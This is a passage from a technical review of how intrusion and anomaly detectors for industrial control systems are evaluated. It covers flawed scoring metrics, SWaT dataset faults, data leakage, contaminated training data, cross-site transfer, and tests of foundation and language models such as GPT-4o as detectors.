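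Event-level scoring treats each attack and each alarm as a unit. In one such measure, enhanced time-series aware precision and recall (eTaPR), an attack counts as detected only if alarms cover a minimum share of it, and an alarm counts as correct only if a minimum share of it lies inside an attack. Half of the credit for each match is for the detection, and the other half depends on the size of the overlap.

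Suppose the minimum overlap is 20% for attacks and 50% for alarms. The flickering detector covers 10% of the attack, so it scores zero. The steady detector covers 80% of the attack, so its recall is (1 + 0.8)/2, or 0.90. Two-thirds of its alarm lies inside the attack, so its precision is (1 + 0.67)/2, or 0.83.

| F1 according to | Flickering detector | Steady detector |
|---|---|---|
| Per-second scoring | 0.15 | 0.73 |
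| Point adjustment | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Composite F1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| eTaPR | 0 | 0.87 |

The result still depends on the minimum chosen. With a minimum of 5% instead of 20%, the flickering detector would count as having found the attack, with a recall of 0.55. eTaPR also doesn't account for how soon the alarm came. Sørbø and Ruocco describe a variant of point adjustment that counts an attack as detected only if an alert comes within a fixed number of time steps after its start. Operators could base that number on how long the tank takes to overflow.

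### Why random alerts score well

Point adjustment favours random alerts most when attacks are long. Imagine a detector that ignores the plant and flags each second with probability p. Its chance of hitting an attack of n seconds at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A random detector that flags 1% of all seconds has about a 10% chance of hitting a ten-second attack and a 70% chance of hitting a two-minute attack, and it is nearly certain to hit a twenty-minute one. Kim and colleagues count about 12.3% of the seconds in SWaT's test period as attacks. If the detector hits every attack, its precision after point adjustment is 0.123 / (0.123 + 0.877 × 0.01), or 0.93, its recall is 1.0, and its F1 is 0.97.

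Kim and colleagues tested this on five public datasets, including SWaT and WADI. They used random numbers as abnormality scores and averaged the results over five seeds. They compared these results with those of an untrained network with random weights and seven published neural-network detectors, using the best published figures where these existed. The table gives F1 for a selection of the results. GDN, a network that learns how sensors relate to one another, was the strongest of the seven detectors on both SWaT and WADI.

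| | SWaT, adjusted | SWaT, unadjusted | WADI, adjusted | WADI, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.11 |
| Untrained network | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| OmniAnomaly | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| GDN | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

With point adjustment, random scores beat all seven published detectors on both water datasets. Without it, the random scores got an F1 of 0.22 on SWaT, the same as a detector that alerts every second would get. On a dataset from computer servers, where the average anomaly lasts only 90 time steps, the random scores reached an adjusted F1 of 0.80 and two published detectors clearly beat them, as the formula predicts.

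An adjusted F1 is therefore a poor predictor of the unadjusted one. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of −0.59 between the two across eight detectors with both scores for SWaT. Much of that negative value comes from one of the eight, the random detector, but the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to outliers, was only 0.07. Some papers report only the adjusted score, so readers cannot recover the unadjusted one.

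### The search for a better measure

Kim and colleagues proposed a repair, PA%K, which counts a whole attack as detected only if the detector flags more than K% of it. With K set to 20, the flickering detector in the example would keep its F1 of 0.15. To avoid choosing K, they averaged F1 over all values of K from 0 to 100. On SWaT, this average was 0.88 for a trained network and 0.41 for random anomaly scores.

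Researchers have since proposed many other measures, and Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether random detectors can also score well on them. Lyu ran detectors with no skill on six benchmarks and counted how often they reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score. For each of the new measures, a single random run reached that level on at most 11% of the recordings.

Reporting only the best of several runs, a habit that Lyu considers endemic in machine learning, can raise a random detector's score. Affiliation F1, a popular measure, rewards alarms for being close in time to an attack. On Lyu's main benchmark of 250 recordings, the best of three random runs reached the 90% mark on this measure for a quarter of the recordings, and the best of 41 reached it for 98%. Measures based on precision and recall over all thresholds were much less affected, because a random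 detector's precision stays close to the base rate however many times it is run. None of the six benchmarks comes from a water plant or other industrial control testbed, and Lyu did not test eTaPR.

Lamberts and colleagues tested affiliation F1 and eTaPR on SWaT, using five published one-class detectors and a sixth that alerted at random half of the time. By affiliation F1, the random detector beat two of the published ones. By eTaPR, all five published detectors scored much worse than when scored second by second, and the best was SIMPLE, a family of plain checks that includes MinMax. A detector that mines logical rules from normal data did best on many of the usual measures, but a plot of its alerts showed many short false alarms. Of all the measures tried, only eTaPR penalised it for them. According to Lamberts and colleagues, a 2022 evaluation by Fung and colleagues also found per-second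 scores misleading for detectors that learn to reconstruct normal data.

No measure has become standard. Up to 2021, only 16 of the 609 industrial papers used any of the newer time-aware measures. Lyu reports that the main measure in TSB-AD, a general benchmark from 2024, is VUS-PR, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and tolerates small errors at the edges of an anomaly. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* argues that flawed evaluation still makes it unclear which detection methods are best, and sets out formal properties that a good measure should have. In November 2026, *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* proposed another measure.

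A plant operator wants to know how many attacks the detector found, how long it took to find them and how many false alarms it raised per week. A single score doesn't show the trade-off between these numbers.

### Faults in SWaT's data and labels

Better metrics cannot correct flaws in a dataset. The 36 attacks in SWaT vary widely in length, and Lamberts and colleagues found that one of them accounts for 63% of all attack samples. The recording has about 54,600 seconds of attack data, so this attack lasted more than nine hours.

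A detector that caught only this long attack, with no false alerts, would have a recall of 0.63 and an F1 of 0.77, nearly the same as the 0.78 of MinMax, which caught 23 attacks. A detector that caught the other 35 attacks completely, also with no false alerts, would have a recall of 0.37 and an F1 of 0.54. The first scores higher, although nothing suggests that the long attack was more dangerous than the rest. Seq2SeqNN, a neural network in the comparison by Lamberts and colleagues, similarly found most of the attacks but missed the long one. Its per-second recall was far below that of the other detectors, but its eTaPR recall was among the best.

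Labels also end too early. Suppose a detector correctly reported abnormal behaviour during the twelve-minute attack on the raw-water tank and the nearly two hours of recovery. It would score 720 true positives and some 7,000 false positives, a precision of about 0.09. Extending the label through the recovery would instead lower the recall of a detector that stopped reporting when the attack ended. Dataset creators could solve this by labelling the attack and its aftermath separately, and Lamberts and colleagues ask them to document how long a plant behaves abnormally after each attack.

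Other parts of the data are labelled "attack" although the plant looks normal. Kim and colleagues arranged short stretches of SWaT data on a map that places similar stretches close together. Most attack stretches formed a cluster far from normal operation, but some lay closer to normal data than to the other attacks, possibly because the label covers a whole period even if the manipulation was intermittent. A detector that raises no alarm during such a stretch loses recall, even though the data contain little sign of an attack.

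Distribution shift between the two parts of the recording causes further errors, even though both parts come from the same laboratory and were recorded within eleven days. For example, the seven signals that MinMax's designers left out differ between the two parts. When such a change has nothing to do with an attack, a one-class detector will raise false alarms on it.

Conti, Donadel and Turrin (2021) found in *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* that almost no paper on the SWaT dataset names the version used, although most descriptions fit the first one. Differences between versions can matter when two detectors' F1 scores differ by only a few hundredths.

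### Leakage through shuffled data

Leakage means that information from the test data reaches the detector before the test. Shuffling a recording of a physical process before splitting it into training and test data can easily cause this. The level in the example tank rises by about half a millimetre a second, so two neighbouring seconds look almost the same. If a researcher randomly assigns 70% of all seconds to training, a test second has a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) of having at least one direct neighbour in the training data, so a detector could do well by remembering what it has seen.

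For a supervised detector, the neighbours include other seconds of the same attack. Each attack type recurs in the gas pipeline data, so after shuffling, the detector has probably also been trained on samples of every type. Lamberts and colleagues point out that it may then detect those attacks but not new ones. Kus and colleagues tested this by withholding attacks from training.

A one-class detector never trains on attack seconds, but shuffling the data before splitting it into training and test sets still lowers its false-positive rate below what it would be on a new day. An unusual but harmless moment in the test set, such as a slow valve, is likely to have close neighbours in the training set, so the detector has learned to treat it as normal.

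In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) compared eleven detectors on SWaT and still split the data without regard to time order for ten of them. They pooled the observations and divided them 70/15/15, with the same share of attacks in each part. They kept the time order only for the eleventh, a network that reads 30 seconds of data at once. They disclose this difference and warn readers not to treat the two kinds of result as directly equivalent. Their pool contains 449,919 samples, exactly the number that Kim and colleagues give for the four days with attacks, so it may exclude the seven days without attacks.

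Splitting by time removes most of this leakage, but not all. Kampourakis and colleagues list other routes, such as scaling the signals by the highest and lowest values of the whole recording, or using overlapping windows that cross the boundary between training and test data. Choosing the alert threshold on the test data is another route, and Kim and colleagues point out that many published detectors use the threshold that gives the best F1 on the test set. Their own comparison also uses the best threshold for each detector, which is fair between detectors but makes all the scores higher than a plant should expect.

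### Simple detectors against deep networks

More capable models often do no better than less capable ones on SWaT, which suggests that the test is unsound or the task is easy. Kim and colleagues found that only two of seven neural-network detectors had a higher unadjusted F1 than an untrained network, and one of those led by just 0.002.

An untrained network can flag many attacks because its small random weights produce an output close to zero, whatever the input. The abnormality score is the distance between input and output, so it in effect measures how large the sensor values are. Many attacks push a value far up, which raises the score. Kim and colleagues got nearly the same result by leaving out the network and using the size of the input as the score.

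Other simple methods also do well. Principal component analysis (PCA), a century-old statistical technique, finds the directions in which signals usually vary together. According to Conti, Donadel and Turrin, a sliding-window version reached a precision of 0.92 and an F1 of 0.88 on SWaT, which they attribute to the many linear relations between the plant's sensors and actuators. That F1 is higher than GDN's 0.81, though the two results come from different papers that may have prepared the data differently.

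Wolsing and colleagues examined 70 earlier approaches, then built MinMax and other simple checks. In tests on four industrial datasets, they found that these checks could match complex detectors. The checks were also easier to move to another plant and easier to understand, since an alert such as "level above 950 mm" shows where to look.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) compared Kitsune, a group of neural networks, with the boxplot method, a textbook way to spot outliers. The test used laboratory traffic that included an infection by Mirai, a program that hijacks internet-connected devices. The two methods performed similarly over all thresholds together, but the boxplot method detected more of the attack traffic at the low false-positive rates that a usable detector needs.

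These results may mean that complex models have little to offer in industrial intrusion detection, or that the staged attacks are too easy to show what such models can do. The untrained network's results support the second explanation, at least for SWaT, because attacks that anyone can find by looking for large values are a poor test of more refined methods. Arp and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their data. They stress that their experiment shows only that a complex detector needs to be compared with a simple one to justify its complexity, not that the boxplot method would find Mirai on a real network.

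Results on WADI give some support to the complex models. GDN reached an F1 of 0.57, compared with 0.35 for the best trivial method. It was also the only published detector that beat the trivial methods in most comparisons without point adjustment. Because WADI has more signals than SWaT, this gap is better evidence for learning relations between sensors than another high score on SWaT, but it comes from one plant with 15 attack periods.

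### The case for shared benchmarks

Despite these faults, abandoning shared datasets would make published results harder to check. Two-thirds of the papers that Lamberts and colleagues surveyed used only private data, so outsiders cannot rescore their detectors, check their labels or look for leakage. The faults in SWaT are well known because hundreds of people have been able to download it. Kim and colleagues showed that random scores beat published detectors, which was possible only because those detectors had been tested on the same recordings.

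Without a common dataset and measure, researchers also cannot tell whether a new detector is an improvement. One with an F1 of 0.95 on its inventor's own testbed may be better or worse than one with 0.80 on SWaT. Kampourakis and colleagues cite KITTI for self-driving cars and GLUE for language processing as examples of stable benchmarks that made systematic comparison possible in other fields. They propose an industrial equivalent with fixed training and test splits and measures that include detection delay and the number of alarms. Its data would come from several levels of the control system and from sources such as simulations, testbeds and real operations.

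The argument justifies using SWaT to compare detectors under the same conditions, but not treating the winning score as a forecast for a plant. A benchmark also becomes less informative as researchers keep adjusting their methods to it, and SWaT's most used recording dates from 2015. Using several datasets from different sources reduces that risk, and 35 public ones were already available for the 609 papers.

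Lamberts and colleagues recommend that researchers publish a detector's alerts along with its scores, as a plain list of the seconds or packets it flagged. Anyone could then score the same alerts with eTaPR or a measure developed later, or check them against a plant's own false-alarm budget, without rebuilding the detector. Researchers who cannot release their data could still publish the alerts with anonymised labels.

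## Experiments that change what the detector has seen

Audits show that detectors often train on data very similar to their test data, but they don't show how much of a high score depends on this similarity. Controlled experiments can measure it. Researchers keep the testbed, algorithm and scoring the same and change one condition, for instance by leaving an attack out of the training data. If the score drops, the change caused the drop. The size of the drop depends on the testbed, so it doesn't predict what would happen at a plant with different equipment and attackers. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) found that detection rates on a simulated chemical process did not carry over to a real facility.

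### Attacks missing from the training data

Kus and colleagues tested three supervised detectors with near-perfect published scores on the gas pipeline data: a random forest, a support vector machine and a recurrent neural network, which reads packets in sequence. They chose these three because the code was public and other researchers had already reproduced the results. They also tried to rebuild detectors from four other papers but could not match the published scores.

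They trained each detector repeatedly, each time moving every packet of one attack category from the training data to the test data. They otherwise kept the usual random 80/20 split and averaged the results over five splits. The effect on recall varied greatly between categories.

| Category left out of training | Detector | Recall when trained on it | Recall when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands that change a parameter | Random forest | 97.8% | 2.2% |
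| Commands that change a device's state | Recurrent network | 90.3% | 6.3% |
| Scans of the system | Support vector machine | about 98% | 28.4% |
| Malicious function codes | Random forest | about 100% | 100% |

Without training examples, the random forest missed 49 of every 50 packets that tampered with a parameter, such as the pressure setpoint. It still caught every attack with a malicious function code, because those attacks use Modbus codes that never occur in normal traffic. Some of the scans, which stayed in the training data, use such codes too. When Kus and colleagues trained the random forest on scans alone, it also caught nearly all the function-code attacks. The perfect score therefore reflects a feature that was already in the training data under another attack category.

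A parameter command can look much like a legitimate one, which probably explains why the detector missed it. Kus and colleagues did not trace the cause for that category, but they did for three attacks that inject random pressure readings. Two of these send impossible values, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, while the third mostly sends values within the normal range, such as 7.52. When the researchers withheld one attack at a time from training, all three detectors still caught the impossible values but missed many of the plausible ones. A random forest trained only on the plausible readings also caught many of the impossible ones.

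A further experiment shows that the remaining recall came almost entirely from training on one similar category of attack. The gas data has two categories of false sensor readings, one naive and one more complex. A random forest trained on every category except the complex readings caught 55.8% of them. A random forest whose only attack examples were naive readings caught 55.0%, so the other five categories added less than one percentage point. The detector recognised complex readings only as far as they resembled naive ones. If it had learned what normal operation looks like, it should have caught them whatever attacks it had trained on.

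Withholding a category hardly changed precision, which rose slightly for the random forest and the support vector machine and fell by at most 1.6 points for the recurrent network. An operator who judged the detector only by its alerts would therefore not notice that it was missing a whole class of attack.

The support vector machine was weaker on function codes, where its recall fell to 54.1%, but its recall was 8 to 20 points higher than that of the other two detectors on withheld commands and on the flood of invalid messages. Kus and colleagues suspect that a detector that fits known attacks very closely is less likely to recognise different ones. Tests of three detectors on one small pipeline are not enough to establish that as a rule. The researchers still split the normal packets at random, so the experiment fairly tests recall on new attacks but not false alarms on a new day.

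### Fewer examples of each attack

Wolsing and colleagues reduced the number of attack packets in the training data instead of removing whole categories. They used the same random forest, support vector machine and gas data, kept all the normal packets, and started with one attack packet before adding more step by step.

When trained on all 48,049 attack packets, the random forest had a precision of 0.998 and a recall of 0.987. With 5,000, its recall was only about 0.44. Between these two points, recall fell almost in a straight line, by about 1.3 percentage points for every thousand packets removed, and below 5,000 it fell even faster. A random sample of 5,000 packets probably still includes nearly all of the 35 attack types, so the detector missed more than half of the attack traffic even though it had probably been trained on most kinds of attack in it.

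Wolsing and colleagues interpret the straight line as overfitting: the detector recognises little beyond the exact misbehaviour in its training data. But their design also reduces attacks from 22% of the training data to about 3%, because the number of normal packets stays constant. A classifier trained on a smaller share of attacks tends to be less likely to report one, and the experiment does not separate this effect from the loss of examples.

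Results for single attack types support the overfitting explanation. One type clears a device's registers with a function code that normal traffic never contains. The random forest needed only three examples to detect it perfectly, but a simple rule listing the permitted codes would detect it without any. The detector learned more slowly on another type, which falsifies sensor readings, and recall kept rising steadily as the researchers added examples.

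### Normal data and settings for one-class detectors

One-class detectors don't need attack examples, but they do need a complete recording of normal operation and suitable settings. Wolsing and colleagues tested both requirements on SWaT, WADI and BATADAL with four such detectors: MinMax; Invariant, which finds rules that always hold in normal data; TABOR, which models the timing of each sensor's cycle and how it relates to other devices; and Seq2SeqNN, a neural network that predicts the next values.

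The researchers gradually shortened the training recording to find out how much normal data the detectors need. Invariant did as well with a quarter of the SWaT data, about a day and a half, as with all of it. On WADI it needed nearly the whole recording. MinMax kept its score on SWaT until less than 40% of the data remained, and on WADI until about 20%. Seq2SeqNN lost much of its performance on WADI and BATADAL with half the training data.

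Scores often fell suddenly instead of gradually. Wolsing and colleagues suggest that the removed stretch contained an event the detector needed to see, and this event seems to differ between detectors. On SWaT, F1 would also drop sharply if a detector missed the one very long attack. In either case, the length of a recording does not show whether it is complete. Invariant and Seq2SeqNN were still improving at the end of the WADI data and might have benefited from more.

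An engineer has to choose a detector's settings, such as MinMax's margin, before training it. Wolsing and colleagues tried up to 10,000 random combinations of settings for each detector and dataset, and scored every version. They tried only a few hundred for the slowest detectors, since training Invariant once on SWaT could take eleven days.

MinMax reached a median F1 of 0.80 on SWaT, close to its best of 0.82. Once the margin was wide enough, widening it further made little difference. TABOR had a median of 0.15 and a best of 0.79. Two of its seven settings interact, so changing one changes the best value of the other. An engineer could install TABOR with reasonable-looking settings and get a detector that barely works. For a plant with no recorded attacks to tune with, the median is a better guide than the best score. Papers usually report only one configuration. Wolsing and colleagues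 suspect that Invariant's designers tuned theirs, because the published results are far above the median.

One possible remedy is to copy settings that worked elsewhere. Wolsing and colleagues took each detector's ten best combinations of settings on one dataset and looked up how they performed on the other two.

| F1 on the new dataset | Best settings found | Copied settings (median) | Random settings (median) |
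|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant, from SWaT to WADI | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| TABOR, from WADI to SWaT | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

In both cases, copying was better than chance. Across all detectors and dataset pairs, however, copied settings did no better on average than random ones and scored 0.18 below the best. The comparison is approximate, because the researchers chose the range of each setting themselves and used the nearest tested combination when they had not tested the exact one. They also cite Fung and colleagues, who found that detectors that reconstruct normal data work well over a broad range of settings. However, Fung and colleagues used attack samples to choose that range, which a plant could not do.

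### Attack data in the "normal" recording

A one-class detector treats everything in its training data as normal, even if an attack was under way during the recording. Ozbek and colleagues describe how attack data can end up in the training set without anyone tampering with the detector. Staff may merge the wrong files, misjudge when an incident began, or never notice it. The researchers deliberately contaminated the SWaT training data of eleven detectors to measure how much this degraded detection.

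The experiments changed the clean training data in three ways. Two versions added attack samples equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the data, one choosing them at random and the other choosing those closest to the average normal state. The third added no attacks but put random noise on the same share of normal samples. Every combination was repeated with three random seeds and always tested on clean data.

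| Detector | F1 with clean training data | F1 in the worst condition |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| PCA | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Random attack samples at the 1% level, equivalent to about 100 minutes in a week of data, cut the local outlier factor's F1 from 0.88 to 0.40. The recurrent autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and rebuilds 30 seconds of data, had the best score with clean data, but the same share of attack samples halved its F1. The noise had little effect, though the researchers tested only one noise level.

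The way each detector defines "normal" explains most of the difference. The local outlier factor compares the density of training data around a new sample with the density around its 20 nearest neighbours. If the training data includes some seconds of an attack, other seconds of that attack fall close to them and look normal. PCA summarises the whole recording in a few directions of common variation, and a small share of odd samples barely changes those directions. Isolation forest, which measures how easily random cuts separate a sample from the rest, was similarly stable but had one of the lowest clean scores.

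Samples chosen to resemble normal operation usually did less damage than random ones at low levels. Ozbek and colleagues point out that a sample can be close to the overall average without being close to the particular samples that a detector compares. They also stress that an attacker could do more damage than either method did, since neither was designed against a specific detector.

Their design probably exaggerates the damage to detectors that rely on neighbours. For every detector except the recurrent network, they split SWaT at random, so the injected seconds come from the same attacks as the test seconds, sometimes from moments before or after. In a plant, the intrusion in the recording might be quite different from the one the detector later has to catch. A real intrusion would also form one continuous stretch rather than seconds scattered across dozens of attacks, so it would mainly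 teach the detector to accept that particular manipulation.

In another respect, the design makes the detectors look better than they would in a working plant, because Ozbek and colleagues reset each detector's alert threshold after contamination by using a clean, labelled set that included attacks. An operator who did not know that the training data contained an intrusion would have no such set. The safest conclusion is that, on this testbed, a ranking based on clean data gave almost no indication of which detectors would still work well after a small mistake in collecting that data.

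### A wireless link and a choice of bins

Plants also change after a detector is trained. In *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026) simulated an industrial system in which they could replace the network cable with a wireless link without changing the physical process. They measured the time between successive messages, which some detectors use to recognise injected or delayed traffic.

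On one connection, messages arrived every 46.06 ms on average over the cable, with a standard deviation of 0.37 ms. A wireless link in perfect condition gave the same figures. Heavy disturbance hardly changed the average but raised the standard deviation to 1.47 ms, and to 1.56 ms on a second connection.

Lenz and colleagues did not measure false alarms, but their figures allow an estimate. If the gaps follow a bell curve and a detector alerts when one differs from the wired average by more than three standard deviations, or 1.11 ms, it would flag 0.3% of normal messages over the cable and about 45% over the disturbed link. On a third connection, the standard deviation was only 0.02 ms over the cable and 0.12 ms over the perfect wireless link, so the same three-standard-deviation rule would flag about 60% of normal messages even on that link. Because only the medium changed, the simulation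 isolates the cause better than a comparison of two plants could, but it does not show how often a real factory's radio link would be this bad.

The simulation was part of an attempt to build one detector for both network traffic and the physical process. Lenz and colleagues used process mining, which learns the usual order of events from a log. Because it needs events and not continuous values, they first had to sort readings such as water levels into bins. They tried several ways of setting the bin boundaries, and the best one depended on the performance measure. Bins with equal numbers of samples, for instance, had an F1 of 0.00 when scored by single samples but 0.23 by eTaPR, which scores whole attacks. They could compare the methods this way only because the benchmark contains labelled attacks.

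### Forecasting models trained on other data

If collecting data and choosing settings are the obstacles, a model that needs neither would be attractive. Time-series foundation models are large networks trained on recordings from many fields, and they can forecast a new signal without further training. A detector can compare the forecast with the real value and alert when the two differ.

*Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Uray, Messineo and colleagues, 2026) tried this on SWaT with TimesFM, Google's forecasting model. The F1 score was close to zero. The forecasting error jumped at the start and end of an attack but nearly vanished in between, because the model bases each forecast on the last 100 readings and soon adapts to the manipulated values. If an attacker held the reported tank level at 700 mm for twelve minutes, the model's input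 would contain only 700 mm readings after the first 100 seconds, and it would correctly predict that the next reading would be 700 mm.

Uray and colleagues then fed the model's internal representation of the data to an isolation forest, which raised F1 to 0.480, still below the 0.833 that PCA had reached on the same benchmark. PCA learns one fixed model of normal operation from the whole training period, so a long manipulation looks abnormal for as long as it lasts. They conclude that untrained forecasting is better at detecting sudden changes than lasting ones. An alert at the start of an attack might be enough for an operator, but a harmless change of operating state could trigger the same alert.

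*Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) reports similar results for two other foundation models, Chronos and MOMENT. Without training on SWaT, these had an F1 between 0.02 and 0.07, against 0.72 for Anomaly Transformer, a network trained on the plant's own data. The foundation models gave a randomly chosen attack window a higher abnormality score than a randomly chosen normal one only 25 to 28% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so attacks were usually more predictable to these models than normal operation.

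Lack of local training does not fully explain the low scores. Two other networks trained on SWaT's normal data and still had an F1 of only about 0.10. They too measured abnormality by how badly they reproduced the data, whereas Anomaly Transformer uses this error for only part of its score. On WADI, the best model without local training scored slightly higher than Anomaly Transformer, 0.156 to 0.150, though neither result is useful.

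These experiments test the simplest way of using such models. Uray and colleagues mention ChronosAD, which uses Chronos to extract features and reports strong results on many benchmarks. They could not tell whether the model, the data or the final detection step explains the difference. *Normality Constraint Learning* (2026) adapts foundation models to anomaly detection instead of using them as they are, and its tests include SWaT.

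### Language models as detectors

Lenz and colleagues hoped that a language model could reason about plant data without any configuration. A computer with 96 GB of graphics memory could not handle the whole SWaT process at once, so they gave the model one stage at a time. It raised alerts almost constantly on every stage except the fifth, where the readings vary little. The test was small, and the paper does not name the model. Other researchers have had more success giving language models a narrower task.

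In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to classify Modbus network messages as normal or critical. They reduced each message to a short line of text with its direction, function code, device, length and timing. The prompt included a few examples and some general principles, such as that reading a value is usually harmless while writing one may not be. They compared the model's answers with those of detectors trained on the full training data.

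On one public dataset, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 98.4% and caught 96% of the critical messages, while the best trained detector caught 88%. On the other, GPT-4o caught every critical message, but its accuracy was 98.2%, compared with 99.9% for the best trained detector. A few examples were nearly as effective as a full training set, probably because GPT-4o had already learned what Modbus function codes mean.

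GPT-4o flagged about 4% of normal messages in the second dataset, judging by the reported figures. On a connection like the one Lenz and colleagues simulated, with a message every 46 ms, this would produce more than 70,000 false alerts a day. Each answer took 0.9 seconds. A thousand answers cost $0.42 to $1.42, so checking every message on that connection would cost roughly $800 to $2,700 a day. Kong and colleagues present the model as an aid for human analysts and say that choosing between two labels is probably easier than real monitoring.

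Another way to limit the cost and the errors is to call the language model only in doubtful cases. Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs*, wrote rules for four kinds of attack on SWaT and passed a 30-second window to a language model only when no rule matched. The combination caught all four attacks within one window and raised no false alarm. It gave the same result with two language models, which suggests that the result came mostly from the rules. The researchers had tuned the rules to SWaT and measured detection only on these four attacks, in about 23 minutes of data. In a longer run over the first 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours), they report alarms in only two short stretches and judged both to be real abnormal behaviour. Even if they were right, a system that averages about one false alarm an hour could still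 raise none in less than three hours.

The best scores come from *IstGPT* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2026), which uses a language model to map the plant but not to judge live data. GPT-4o reads the plant's technical documents, diagrams and sample data, and draws a graph of which sensors and actuators influence one another. It then checks the graph for missing devices and implausible links and revises it. A separate neural network uses the graph to learn normal operation and raises an alert when it cannot reproduce the current readings. The detector reached an F1 of 0.951 on SWaT and 0.883 on WADI, or 0.867 and 0.849 when scored with eTaPR.

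Zhang and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time and showed that the quality of the graph matters. Replacing GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5 lowered F1 on SWaT from 0.951 to 0.734. Leaving out the checking step cut the score by about half on average. Newer language models are much more capable than GPT-4o, so the same method might now produce better graphs.

The headline scores call for some caution. Zhang and colleagues chose the alert threshold that gave the highest F1, which can only be computed with labelled attacks. They also used only part of the usual SWaT test set, with attacks in 30% of the samples instead of 12%. At least about half of those attack samples must come from the longest attack, because the other 35 attacks combined are too short to supply them all. The published precision and recall imply false alerts on about 1% of normal seconds, or about 800 seconds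 a day. For three of the twelve rival detectors, the paper reports exactly the same precision, recall and F1 on SWaT as on a robotic arm. Such matches are unlikely by chance, so at least some of the comparisons probably contain a copying error.

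## Tests across networks and from simulator to plant

All the experiments on SWaT and the gas pipeline trained and tested the detector on the same testbed. An operator could take a detector to another site either by installing the trained model, with the weights and alert thresholds it learned elsewhere, or by using only the method to train a new model on some weeks of local data.

People call both moving a trained model to a new site and refitting a method there generalisation, but the two fail for different reasons. A moved model fails if the new site's data differ from the data it learned from. A refitted method has learned the local levels and timing, so it fails only if the local recording is incomplete or if its way of telling normal from abnormal does not suit the new process. Poor results from a moved model are therefore no evidence against the method, and a method that does well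 after refitting may still need local training at every site.

### Four small models on two unfamiliar networks

In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) tested detectors for the industrial internet of things (IIoT), meaning sensors, controllers and other industrial devices connected over internet protocols. These detectors often have to fit on small devices, so the researchers used a decision tree and three neural networks (feed-forward, convolutional and recurrent), each under 8 KB. They trained all four on Edge-IIoTset, a testbed recording with fourteen categories of attack, then ran them unchanged on Gotham 2025, which contains traffic from 104 internet-connected devices, and on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, from an industrial control testbed.

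The three datasets record different details, so the models could use only what the datasets have in common. These 16 yes-or-no features cover the transport protocol, four control flags in the packet header, and the source and destination ports (the numbers that direct traffic to a program on a device). WUSTL-IIoT-2021 has no flags, so the researchers set those four features to zero for that dataset.

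| F1 | Edge-IIoTset (home) | Gotham 2025 | WUSTL-IIoT-2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.972 | 0.180 | 0.134 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.972 | 0.253 | 0.104 |
| Convolutional network | 0.971 | 0.192 | 0.102 |
| Recurrent network | 0.971 | 0.275 | 0.093 |
| Flagging everything | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The last row follows from the share of attacks in each test set, which is about half in the home test set, 10.6% in Gotham and 7.3% in WUSTL-IIoT-2021. On WUSTL-IIoT-2021, no model beat an alarm that is always on. The different attack shares explain little of the fall in F1, because the decision tree would still have scored about 0.95 on Gotham and 0.93 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021 if it had kept its home recall of 0.951 and its false-positive rate of about 0.7%.

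The published precision and recall show that the models failed badly. On WUSTL-IIoT-2021, all four flagged 98 or 99% of normal traffic. The recurrent network flagged only 67% of attacks, so most of the little traffic it let through was malicious. On Gotham, the decision tree flagged 57% of attacks and 56% of normal traffic, which is no better than random guessing. The recurrent network did somewhat better, flagging 61% of attacks and 34% of normal traffic.

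To find the cause, Hakim and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to the models' decisions. In both the decision tree and the feed-forward network, the five most influential features all described ports. The tree relied most on whether a packet had no destination port. This was true of 40.5% of the attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset, the training dataset, but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT-2021, so the tree's main sign of an attack was rare in the other two datasets.

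The researchers had tried to prevent this by sorting ports into four broad categories, because detectors are known to memorise port numbers, but the models then relied on the categories. Removing ports altogether may not be enough either. Hakim and colleagues cite 2026 work by Bilal and colleagues that excluded both addresses and ports and still found F1 losses of up to thirty percentage points between datasets.

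The 16 features also limit what the test can show. They allow at most 1,024 different inputs, or 64 where the flags are missing. A command to open a valve and a request to read a tank level can give these models identical inputs. A detector that uses function codes, timing or measurements might transfer better or worse. None of the three datasets comes from a working plant.

Hakim and colleagues scored each network a second time on samples they describe as balanced between attacks and normal traffic. The published scores imply that these samples held about 37% attacks for WUSTL-IIoT-2021 and only about 10% for Gotham. The decision tree's F1 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021 rose from 0.134 with the natural share of attacks to 0.530 on the "balanced" sample, although its recall stayed at 0.976. On Gotham its F1 went from 0.180 to 0.171, so WUSTL-IIoT-2021 went from looking like the harder network to looking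 like the easier one. The mix of attacks and normal traffic accounts for the whole reversal, because flagging everything in a sample with 37% attacks yields an F1 of 0.54.

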